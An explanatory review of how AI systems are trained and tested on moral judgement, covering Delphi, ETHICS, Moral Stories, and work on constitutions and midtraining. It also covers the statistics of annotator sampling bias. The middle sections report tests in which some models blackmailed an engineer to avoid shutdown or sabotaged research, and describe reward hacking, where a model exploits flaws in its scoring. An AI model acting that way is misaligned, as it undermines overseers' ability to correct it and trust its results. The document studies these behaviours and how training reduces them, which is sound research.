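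How many examples a model needs therefore depends on how much the details of a case change one another's moral significance, as they often do. For example, a fire justifies shouting in a library. If the speaker is lying about the fire, shouting is wrong again, perhaps worse than shouting for no reason. If the speaker is lying to get people away from a gunman, shouting is acceptable. A model that has learned only a separate weight for each detail will treat the fire as a reason in favour of shouting even when the speaker is lying about it.

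Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy from only 1,400 items, which suggests that most everyday cases involve few such interactions between details. But cases appear in a held-out test in proportion to how often they occur in the source material, so a model could misjudge every case that depends on three interacting details and lose little accuracy if those cases are rare.

### The gaps that users found

When the team put Delphi online, the public sent it more than four million queries, which exposed gaps that the held-out test had missed. Delphi had particular trouble with queries that named a social identity, such as "black people walking towards you at night", and queries that weighed an atrocity against a benefit, such as "mass genocide for greater good". Jiang and colleagues say that the Norm Bank under-represented such topics. This is plausible, because the collection was built mostly from forum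 posts about family, work and friendship, where people rarely ask about atrocities.

To fix Delphi, the team trained a new model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and new labels for 78,131 queries from the demo. About 13,000 of these queries concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality. The rest were frequent queries on general subjects. At least three annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it wrong.

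The team measured the effect by using its 8,094 human-rights statements again. The error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, or from about 105 statements to 55. With "should have" in place of "have", the rate fell only from 0.19% to 0.14%, a difference of about four statements.

Jiang and colleagues show that the improvement was uneven across groups. The error rate fell from 6.07% to 2.02% for socio-economic groups and from 0.63% to 0.13% for race and ethnicity. It stayed at 0.39% for disability and rose from 0.22% to 0.44% for religion, although with 38 statements per identity, that rise could be as little as one error becoming two.

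Delphi+ is good evidence that labels aimed at a known gap can reduce errors there without harming performance elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the choice of topics caused the improvement, because the team did not train a comparison model on the same number of new labels about ordinary topics. For the new labels, annotators also reviewed a proposed answer instead of writing their own, which may have inclined them to accept it.

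The human-rights statements test the identity gap but not extreme trade-offs, which the team tested with its rule-based hybrid system. They also cannot show whether Delphi+ does better on gaps that no user has found. The method depends on people running into failures first, which is acceptable for a research demo but a poor plan for a system that makes decisions.

Meanwhile, two-way accuracy on the free-form part of the Norm Bank hardly changed, at 93.5% for Delphi and 93.4% for Delphi+. A developer who tracked only this score would have missed both the gap and the fix.

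### Tests that differ from the training data on purpose

Developers can look for some gaps before release by separating the training examples from the test examples along a chosen line. *Moral Stories* does this in three ways with its 12,000 stories:

- For unfamiliar norms, software groups the norms by meaning into 1,000 clusters, and the stories from the most isolated clusters go into the test.
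- For telltale words, it finds the 100 words that lean most heavily towards either moral or immoral actions, and the test gets the stories that contain fewest of them.
- For near-identical actions, the test gets the stories whose moral and immoral actions differ by the fewest edits.

The team trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to decide whether an action is moral, and gave it increasing amounts of information.

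| What the model sees | Unfamiliar norms | Few telltale words | Near-identical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Removing telltale words hurt the model's performance more than removing familiar norms, so part of its apparent moral skill depended on vocabulary. This happened even though workers were told to avoid loaded words such as "steal". Extra context reduced the differences between the tests. The 99% in the last row calls for caution because workers tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones. The model scored 98–99% from the consequence alone, so it could succeed by recognising unhappy endings.

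The unfamiliar norms were also not very different from the others. Clusters of norms averaged 0.16 in the test and 0.05 in training on the team's scale of isolation, where zero means that a cluster has an identical neighbour. The same workforce wrote all the stories, following the same instructions.

The hard test set in ETHICS produced much larger drops. Hendrycks and colleagues' best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on the hard one. Random guessing averages 24.2%, because three of the five parts give credit only if the model gets a whole group of related examples right. BERT-base, a smaller model, fell from 51.6% to 24.0%, which is no better than random. On commonsense morality alone, its score fell from 86.5% to 48.7%.

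Part of the drop comes from the filter itself rather than from missing moral knowledge. Keeping the examples that trained models get wrong lowers scores, and it can also increase the share of wrong labels. GPT-3, which Hendrycks and colleagues tested without training it on ETHICS, fell by only seven points on average, from 39.3% to 32.3%. We would expect this smaller drop if the trained models had learned cues specific to the dataset and the filter had removed those cues.

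ETHICS deliberately leaves out divisive cases, except for about 1,000 collected as a separate test of whether trained models are less confident about them than about clear cases. The three models, trained only on clear cases, had little ability to recognise unclear ones, scoring 56%, 58% and 69% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

The clearest evidence on coverage comes from hate speech. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on Dynahate, a dataset for which people wrote or adapted examples over four rounds of increasing difficulty. In the first round, the writers tried to fool a hate-speech detector. In the second they altered those examples, in the third they adapted real hateful posts, and in the fourth they looked for difficult cases about an assigned target group. Jiang and colleagues trained three models on 100 examples from the first round, and then on 100 from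 each round. The models were T5, UNICORN (T5 with added training on commonsense questions) and Delphi (UNICORN with the Norm Bank). The scores are F1, which combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

| Training examples | Model | Test on round 1 | Test on rounds 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from round 1 | T5 | 86.7 | 56.1 |
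| 100 from round 1 | UNICORN | 86.9 | 62.3 |
| 100 from round 1 | Delphi | 86.3 | 67.6 |
| 100 from each round | T5 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| 100 from each round | UNICORN | 87.7 | 75.1 |
| 100 from each round | Delphi | 88.8 | 79.6 |

The three models score about the same on the first round, where training and test examples are of the same kind. On the later rounds Delphi leads T5 by 11.5 points, so its broad moral training helped most where the examples were unfamiliar. But adding 300 examples from the later rounds to T5's training set raised its score on those rounds by almost 20 points, much more than the whole Norm Bank had done for Delphi. Although the added examples also made the training set four times larger, size alone probably explains little of the gain, because T5 improved by only half a point on the first round.

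Results from the same three models show that general knowledge can partly substitute for moral examples. After training on only 100 examples from the justice part of ETHICS, T5 scored 21.1% on the hard justice test, UNICORN 36.3% and Delphi 43.3%. More of the improvement came from the commonsense questions than from the Norm Bank. On the duty part, the scores were 11.0%, 17.5% and 31.0%, and the Norm Bank contributed more. ALBERT-xxlarge, a much smaller model than Delphi, scored 38.2% on the hard justice test after training on the full set of about 22,000 examples.

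### From one platform to another

Another test uses classifiers that label the moral values expressed in a text, such as care or authority. Researchers have built similar collections of examples for these classifiers from Twitter, Reddit and the news. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) calls a test "within-domain" if the classifier is trained and tested on the same source, and "cross-domain" if it is tested on a different one. These correspond closely to held-out and out-of-distribution tests.

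Early results on transfer to new sources were fairly hopeful. Trager and colleagues trained one model on their Reddit comments and another on a Twitter collection, with equal numbers of examples for each label, and called the transfer between them encouraging. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on Twitter, Reddit and news together performed well on four outside datasets without further training. These datasets included 115 short vignettes by psychologists and 29,000 rules from Social Chemistry.

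Scoring each value separately revealed severe failures that the averages had hidden. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports these scores for classifiers trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit, or the reverse. For fairness, the F1 score fell to 0.34 for one model and 0.36 for another. For authority, models trained on Twitter found only 1–2% of the relevant comments on Reddit, though when they flagged one, they were right almost as often as before. They had learned the language people on Twitter use to talk about authority, and that language rarely matched Reddit's.

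Missing situations are only one possible reason a classifier scores lower on a new platform. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) points out that these collections also differ in their topics, their instructions and whether a few experts or a crowd labelled them. The labels can differ too. Trager and colleagues divide fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes their labels hard to compare with the Twitter label. The score can therefore drop because the language is new or because the annotators there meant something else by "fairness".

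*Less Is Moral* (2026) introduces CHARM, a classifier trained on 30% of the older Twitter, Reddit and news collections plus a set of examples with written reasons. CHARM beat Mformer, which was trained on the full collections, on all five out-of-distribution datasets. A smaller collection can therefore support better transfer, but this result doesn't show that the smaller size helped, because CHARM also added written reasons and changed the model design.

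Another possibility is to skip the training and prompt a large language model. Results from 2025 differ on how well this works. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that small trained classifiers beat large prompted models by wide margins. The large models missed moral content, and better prompts helped little. In *MoVa* (2025), by contrast, asking about all the values together instead of one at a time raised F1 scores by 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the value.

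### Where newer models stand

Most of the moral judgement scores above are for models from 2019 to 2023, and parts of the older benchmarks are too easy to be useful for testing newer models. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports a pilot in which six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, all scored 100% on 100 items from Moral Stories. Each item states the norm that separates its two actions, which largely gives away the answer.

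Not every recent model does this well. In the main run, with 400 items, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 74.8% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B 49.9%, which is about what random guessing would produce with two options. Trouble with the question format seems at least as likely an explanation for Qwen's score as a lack of moral knowledge. A model that can discuss ethics fluently can probably tell a security camera from an electric fence that shocks a child, which is one of the dataset's pairs.

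The other benchmarks look less saturated, partly because of how answers are scored. On 100 items from the commonsense part of ETHICS, the six OpenAI models scored between 67% and 84%. Some of the errors were answers that the scoring software could not read because they were hedged or gave the verdict in forum slang. On Social Chemistry's five-point scale, the three models in the main run scored between 50% and 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. A model has to match the exact grade that one worker chose, and the choice between "bad" and "very bad" may depend more on the worker than on the action.

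It is still useful to compare a model's accuracy with the score from always giving the same answer. In the sample from the virtue part of ETHICS, the right answer was "the trait does not apply" 88.3% of the time. GPT-5 scored 40.0% and the other two models scored under 30%, so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten all three. Huang and colleagues found that the models answered too often that a trait applied. In the well-being sample, every item had the same correct answer, so accuracy could not measure whether a model can tell different cases apart.

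High scores may also reflect memorisation. Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry were all public before these models existed, so a model may have seen the test items and their answers during its general training. Huang and colleagues say they did not test for this. If it happened, the test items were not held out, and a score of 100% cannot show whether a model has learned to judge such stories or has already seen these ones.

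## Judging cases that the training data leave out

Delphi's composition experiment suggested that training examples should resemble the cases a model will judge, but developers cannot do this for cases they have not foreseen. They can keep collecting examples and hope the gaps stay small, or they can try to teach the model the reasons behind the verdicts so that it can work out new cases. The most detailed comparison of the two approaches comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

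### A gap between chatting and acting

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in invented ethical dilemmas. In one, the model could read and send emails, and it read that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer. Almost any annotator would label this as wrong, and Claude 4 would probably have said the same if a user had asked.

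Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left out this kind of situation. They favour the last. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data were chats, with hardly any examples of the model acting through tools such as email. They hypothesise that in cases that the safety training didn't cover, a model falls back on habits from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text of every kind. That text includes a lot of science fiction, and a prompt about a threatened AI that knows a secret reads like the start of a thriller.

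Two results support this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training had mainly shaped the character named Claude. A model's misconduct also fell after it was trained on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories about well-behaved AIs, although the stories were not about blackmail.

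The case against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that conduct kept improving during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. But they used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result gives little evidence about whether training in coding or mathematics had caused the problem.

### The same verdict with and without reasons

To cover the missing cases, the team had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined the unethical option. Training on these cut average misconduct from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, a small improvement given how closely the training scenarios resembled the tests.

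Next they changed how the model explained its choices. They generated the answers with added instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, then deleted these instructions before training. In the new answers the model still declined, but it also discussed the ethics of the choice, and misconduct fell to about 3%. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

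The best dataset looked much less like the test. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. In one example, a user who runs cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, explains why operators, executives and perhaps regulators should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

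| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 without any of these | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, right action and ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' questions | about 3 million | 2% |
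| Advice, without the final rewriting of replies | about 3 million | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct. Training on near-copies can improve a test score while hiding the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, had a blackmail rate close to zero but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training data.

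The last row of the table suggests that reasons alone are not always enough. After drafting each reply, Claude compared it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document about how the company intends Claude to behave, and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step the advice barely helped, even though a prompt had already asked for replies in line with the constitution and the drafts presumably contained reasons too. Near-copies with reasons reached 3% without rewriting. Examples far from the test therefore seem to help only when their reasoning is carefully worked out, while cruder examples can be enough when they closely resemble the test.

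Kutasov and colleagues also tried widening the range of situations without writing new moral content. They took chats in which a user makes a harmful request, left the request unchanged, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were no use for the request. Training on a mix that included these versions still made the model improve faster on the misconduct tests, by a "small but significant" amount. Because the team changed the tools and the instructions together, it is unclear which helped. The result means that the format of a case matters as well as its subject when measuring situation coverage.

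### What carries over to human annotation

Claude wrote the dilemmas, replies and revisions, no crowd labelled them, and Anthropic wrote the standard. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith call the document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude and acknowledge contributions from several Claude models. In Coyne's terms, this is the extension model, with an AI in place of the annotator.

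The constitution generally favours judgement over strict rules and explains the rules it does set. Askell and Carlsmith argue that unexplained rules tend to generalise worse than a few well-understood ones. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might become the kind of entity that protects itself first. The results on advice fit this view, although they come from the same company and do not include a comparison of explained and unexplained rules.

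Human annotation that records only a label resembles the weakest dataset in the table. "It's bad to help a friend spread fake news" gives the right answer but not the reason for it. Asking annotators for reasons would cost more per example, but if anything like the Anthropic result holds, a few thousand answers with reasons could be more useful than many times that number without them. Many annotation projects check only whether the labels agree, but a second person could also check each reason against an agreed standard and revise it, as in the rewriting step.

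An experiment at OpenAI shows how much the grading criterion matters. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations generated by a language model, and rewarded answers for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model beat an equally trained baseline on 44 of 53 tests built by other people or for other purposes. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, compared with seven under the first criterion. Since the situations were identical, the gain came from what the grader rewarded. An annotation project could likewise collect an excellent range of cases and waste it by asking annotators which answer is more helpful.

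Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested transfer between subjects. When they limited the new conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including one that measures cheating on impossible coding tasks. In the main experiment, the model trained on all subjects refused 23.9% of the test requests and the baseline 13.2%, so some of the improvement could have come from caution. Refusals in ordinary chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the team compared only cases that neither model refused, the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 tests.

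This work is hard to apply to a crowd of annotators for two reasons. First, the Anthropic replies all follow one document, so the reasons they give mostly agree. Annotators who disagree about mercy killing would give good reasons for opposite verdicts, and none of these experiments shows what a model learns from such conflicting reasons. Second, the tests mostly concern conduct that few people would defend, such as blackmail and cheating. They show that a model can apply a widely shared verdict in an unfamiliar setting, which is easier than judging a case where people disagree about the verdict.

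### Training a model on an ethical theory

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, come closer to disputed cases. They started with 680 dilemmas from an earlier collection, MoralChoice, on which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian (which action does the most good), a deontologist (what duty requires) and a virtue ethicist (what a good person would do). The action it chose under each theory became the label for that theory. In a dilemma about whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again, the utilitarian label was to kill him and the other two were to refuse.

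The theories led to different actions in 171 dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, with a separate run for each theory, and tested it on 50 others. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword typical of the theory, up to 2 points. A wrong answer full of keywords could therefore earn at most 1 point, less than the 3 points for a right answer with none.

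They report an alignment score for each theory *f*,

score(*f*) = exp(*s*(*f*) / τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*g*) / τ), summed over all three theories *g*,

where *s*(*f*) is in effect the share of dilemmas on which the model agrees with the theory's labels, and τ controls how strongly the formula exaggerates differences. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The score for virtue ethics started at 0.586 and fell during training.

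A score of 0.964 could reflect much less than 96.4% agreement. If τ were 0.1, a model that agreed with the utilitarian labels 70% of the time and with each of the others 30% of the time would score 0.965. A model might also reach such a score by always picking the second action, if the prompts kept the order of the options. Across the 680 dilemmas, the second action was the utilitarian label about 281 times, the deontological label 171 times and the virtue label 192 times, or 644 times in all. Each of the 171 dilemmas where the theories disagree accounts for one or two of these, so all three theories can have chosen the second action together in at most 157 dilemmas. The second action is therefore the utilitarian one in at least 124 of the 171 disputed dilemmas, or about 73%, and a model could match those labels without any grasp of utilitarianism. The deontological result is harder to explain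 this way, because always picking the first action would also have matched most of the virtue labels, and the virtue score fell to 0.079.

All the dilemmas come from one dataset, so the test is held-out, not out-of-distribution as An and Du describe it. They report the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas during training, which inflates the results. The deontological model's score, for example, peaked halfway through training and then fell. They did not train a model without the keyword reward, so the experiment cannot show whether rewarding a theory's language added anything to rewarding its verdicts. It does show that about a hundred examples can strongly change which side a small model takes in similar dilemmas.

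### Teaching the principles themselves

Another approach is to train a model on documents about its principles before it learns to chat. The documents imitate ordinary text such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by combining documents about the model's constitution with stories about admirable AIs. When they turned the same documents into questions and answers, the models remembered the constitution less well. This may be because pretraining has already taught a model to learn facts from documents, while chat data mostly teach it to use those facts.

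Li and colleagues call their version of this method model spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and chat training. They found that such documents can shape what a model later generalises from its chat examples, and that explaining the reasons for a behaviour can help. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), Google DeepMind followed their method and parts of Anthropic's, using its own model, Gemini 3 Flash.

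The DeepMind team listed desirable traits, then generated documents about a Gemini that has them and chats in which the model advises users with difficult problems. It ran four tests unlike those chats, including Anthropic's email scenarios and long conversations with a simulated patient who has delusions. The advice chats improved results on all four tests, some only mildly, and the documents improved results on most. As at Anthropic, critiquing and rewriting the drafts seemed to be the most important stage.

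This replication is useful because a different company got the method to work on a different model. It is only partly independent, since the team used Anthropic's pipeline. It also did not repeat the comparison between answers with and without ethical reasons. The team spent many weeks on midtraining without a positive result and often damaged the model's other abilities.

Two further studies used text based on a constitution. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small add-ons for language models on such text, which contained no harmful requests. The models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, especially in long conversations. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* (2026) describes a study that used Anthropic's constitution in midtraining.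 The models blackmailed less than a control model and gave better answers to unfamiliar safety questions, even after further training on unrelated tasks. Some of the other advantages faded, particularly when the models came under pressure or faced conflicting values. This is a serious limit, because those conditions make a moral case complex.

### Reciting a principle without applying it

One can accept all these results and still doubt that principles replace examples. A rule against noise in libraries needs an exception for emergencies, but that exception doesn't specify what counts as an emergency. Someone has to judge which cases the words cover, and a model can learn the words without learning to make that judgement.

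Developers have run into this problem. The DeepMind team's early midtrained models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. However, models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that the knowledge affected their behavior.

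Written principles can also fail to settle a case. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that brought principles in developers' specifications into conflict. They found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguous passages. A model that had memorised such a specification would still need another source of judgement for these cases.

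*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a striking example of a principle that did not carry over. It examines reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by making a program exit before anyone can test it. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated situations. A single instruction saying that hacking is acceptable in this exercise largely prevents this wider misbehaviour if it is present throughout training, apparently because the model no longer treats hacking as a sign of bad character.

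Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 documents describing hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. This worked by every direct measure. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. Yet after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more widely than models not trained on the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Questioning the model before it learned to hack would have given the wrong impression of how that training would affect it.

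The documents did have an effect, however, when Jose and Stastny used them to link hacking with particular ethical views that had no earlier connection to it. Models that learned to hack adopted those views. They conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. If this holds for moral judgement generally, principles would be least reliable where a model has learned a prejudice in pretraining, even though developers need them most in those cases.

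OpenAI found a weaker effect than Anthropic did. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes training a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs that choose well, including why they rejected the alternative. A second model was trained on documents about AIs that choose badly. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to this material, but the two did not differ consistently in more realistic chats and tasks, and further training in mathematics and coding mattered more than either set of documents. OpenAI deliberately left out ordinary safety training, whereas Anthropic added chat examples and safety-focused reinforcement learning. Such documents may therefore need to be combined with examples of the right conduct, although the two companies' models and documents also differed.

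The effects of training on a more specific moral value can also fade. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that associate good AI systems with concern for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, while a model trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The comparison is uneven because the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens on the subject and the second from 0.19 million. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

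The sceptic is right that a written principle is not enough by itself, but bare labels are not enough either. Training on the near-copies, which showed the right action with little moral reasoning, left two thirds of the misconduct in place. The advice data that worked so well for Anthropic consist of examples that each tie a principle to a case, and Kutasov and colleagues themselves recommend teaching principles and demonstrations together.

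### Who should write the reasons

If reasons matter, it also matters who writes them, and model-written data tend to be repetitive. The DeepMind team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example looked sensible, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" In another dataset, more than a fifth of the replies opened by validating the user's emotions, and models trained on it began to do the same. The team now uses software to search for such patterns before training.

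Anthropic similarly asks for a hundred types of text when generating documents, requests critical as well as favourable views of the constitution, and bans overused names such as Chen and Sarah. These measures vary the style and setting more than the moral outlook, because the final step in producing the advice data still brings every reply closer to the same constitution. That step reduced misconduct from 19% to about 1%. Some narrowing of views may therefore be part of why the method works, so a developer who wants many moral traditions in the data cannot assume that the benefit would remain.

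*Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on November 23, 2026, proposes that AI companies pay scholars and moralists from different traditions to write out in detail how they would approach a set of hard cases. These contributors could also play the part of the AI in long conversations, which would produce material faster than writing essays. Part of the collection would serve as a test set. The post argues that companies already pay professionals for examples of how to use PowerPoint, and that model-written documents are less diverse than human ones.

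The cost depends almost entirely on the size of the dataset. The power-grid conversation, which Anthropic chose at random, has about 1,100 tokens, including a reply of some 550 words. If it is typical, the whole advice dataset holds around 2,700 replies, or 1.5 million words. Fifty people each writing 1,000 careful words a day could produce that in six weeks. The post tentatively suggests two gigabytes or more, which is over 300 million words of English and would take the same fifty people about thirty years. A large company could easily afford a dataset the size of Anthropic's, but the larger one would require thousands of writers or a lot of recorded conversation.

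However much developers spend on examples, they still have to decide what a model should learn when the writers disagree. Suppose a Catholic theologian and a utilitarian each write an excellent answer about mercy killing. A model trained on both might learn to set out the two positions fairly. It might also learn to guess which one the user would prefer and argue for that. Labelling each answer with its tradition could help the model present both fairly, but a model that has to act still needs some way to choose between them.

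An experiment could separate the effect of human authorship from the effect of having several moral standards. Researchers could give the same 2,700 dilemmas to a model that follows one constitution, to people who follow that constitution, and to people who each reason from their own tradition. They would train a new model on each set of answers, then test all three on blackmail and on disputed cases such as mercy killing. If the two models trained on constitution-based answers behaved alike and the third did worse on blackmail, the benefit of the training would seem to depend more on a consistent standard than on who wrote the answers.

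## Whose moral judgements the data represent

A pool of annotators is representative if its answers match those of a stated population, and diverse if its members differ in background or moral outlook. A pool can have either property without the other.

Suppose that 80% of a country belongs to a religious majority. Within that majority, 30% accept mercy killing, compared with 80% of everyone else, so 40% of the whole country accepts it. A developer who wants variety recruits equal numbers of annotators from the two groups and finds that 55% accept it. This pool mixes the two groups as evenly as possible, but its majority view is the opposite of the country's.

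Weighting can correct this. If the developer counts each religious annotator's answer four times, the figure returns to 40%. But weighting works only if the religious annotators resemble other religious people. If religious people who do small online jobs are more liberal than those who don't, and half of them accept mercy killing, the weighted figure is 56%, and the developer could not detect the error from the labels.

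### A million volunteers worth forty people

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much damage this kind of selection does. In the identity that Meng (2018) presents in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, every member of a population has an answer *Y* (say 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "wrong") and a second number *R*, which is 1 if the person takes part and 0 if not. Then

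sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between *R* and *Y* across the whole population, *f* is the share of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers.

The identity is algebraic, so it holds for every sample. The mean among participants is the average of *R* × *Y*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y*, divided by *f*. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives the formula.

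Take one million volunteers from a population of 250 million, with a correlation of 0.01 between taking part and calling an act acceptable. Here *f* is 0.004 and the square root is 15.8. If the population divides evenly on the question, σ is 0.5 and the error is 7.9 percentage points. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of 0.5 / √*n*, which reaches 7.9 points when *n* is 40. The million volunteers are therefore worth about 40 people chosen at random. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the equivalent random sample is at most

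*f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²)

The developer would have no warning of this. The usual margin of error for a million answers is a tenth of a percentage point, so the result would be 57.9%, give or take 0.1 points, when the truth is 50%. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this problem, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

The correlation is only 0.01 mainly because hardly anyone takes part. In this example, people who accept the act are still over a third more likely to volunteer than those who reject it (46 in every 10,000, compared with 34). In a random sample from a population of *N* people, the correlation is on the order of 1/√*N*, according to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026). For 250 million people, that is about 0.00006.

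Another million volunteers in the same proportions would leave the result at 57.9%. When a question divides people evenly and one side is *k* times as likely to take part as the other, even an enormous pool of volunteers measures the split no more accurately than ((*k* + 1) / (*k* − 1))² people chosen at random.

| How much likelier one side is to take part | That side's share of the pool | Equivalent random sample |
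|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | about 40,000 |
| 10% | 52.4% | about 440 |
| 37% | 57.9% | about 40 |
| 100% | 66.7% | 9 |

Errors of this size occur in practice. Meng calculated that a huge collection of survey answers about the 2016 US presidential election was only as accurate as a random sample of about 400, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that two very large surveys overestimated the US vaccination rate by 9 and 16 percentage points in March 2021. In India, a vaccination survey of about 25,000 people was less accurate than one of about 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023). Choosing respondents who resemble the population may not prevent such errors. The 2024 election poll in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias* chose respondents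 this way, but its effective sample sizes in the biggest states were still over 99% smaller than the nominal ones.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies the identity to machine-learning data and concludes that quantity cannot make up for biased sampling. Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, since that requires the answers of people who did not take part. Researchers caught the vaccine surveys' errors by comparing their results with official counts of doses, but no such count exists for moral beliefs. The nearest substitute would be to ask a random sample some of the same questions.

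The identity also assumes that each recorded answer is the person's real answer. *Big data, big problems* (2021) points out that the identity does not directly apply when answers contain measurement error, and that two large errors can cancel out to leave a small total error. Annotators introduce measurement error when they misread a scenario or follow instructions they disagree with.

### When a narrow pool does little harm

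The last factor in the identity, σ, shrinks as more people agree. If 95% of the population condemns an act, σ is 0.22 and the same million volunteers would be off by only 3.4 points, too little to change the majority label. The make-up of the pool matters most for disputed cases, where an error of a few points can reverse the label.

Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi with a similar argument, citing evidence that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, along with research on homicide laws, on cooperation in 60 societies and on life-and-death dilemmas in 42 countries. This evidence makes it plausible that American labels for stabbing a neighbour would work almost anywhere. It gives much weaker support for relying on them for funeral behaviour or mercy killing, since two societies can both prohibit murder and still disagree about which killings count as murder.

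### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is the best-known attempt to collect moral judgements worldwide. It was an online game about a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone, and the player chose who would die. Millions of people played, and the research team published the results in 2018.

All of those players selected themselves. They needed an internet connection, some free time and enough interest in driverless cars to keep playing. If people on one side of an evenly divided question were 10% more likely to play than people on the other, the whole experiment would measure world opinion on that question about as accurately as a random sample of 440 people. The real difference is probably larger than 10%. Comparing players from two countries avoids the problem only if the same kinds of people play in both.

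The game also covered only one narrow type of situation. More players would have made the answers about cars more precise but added nothing about lying, loyalty or care for a parent. A few thousand forum posts cover a wider range of situations.

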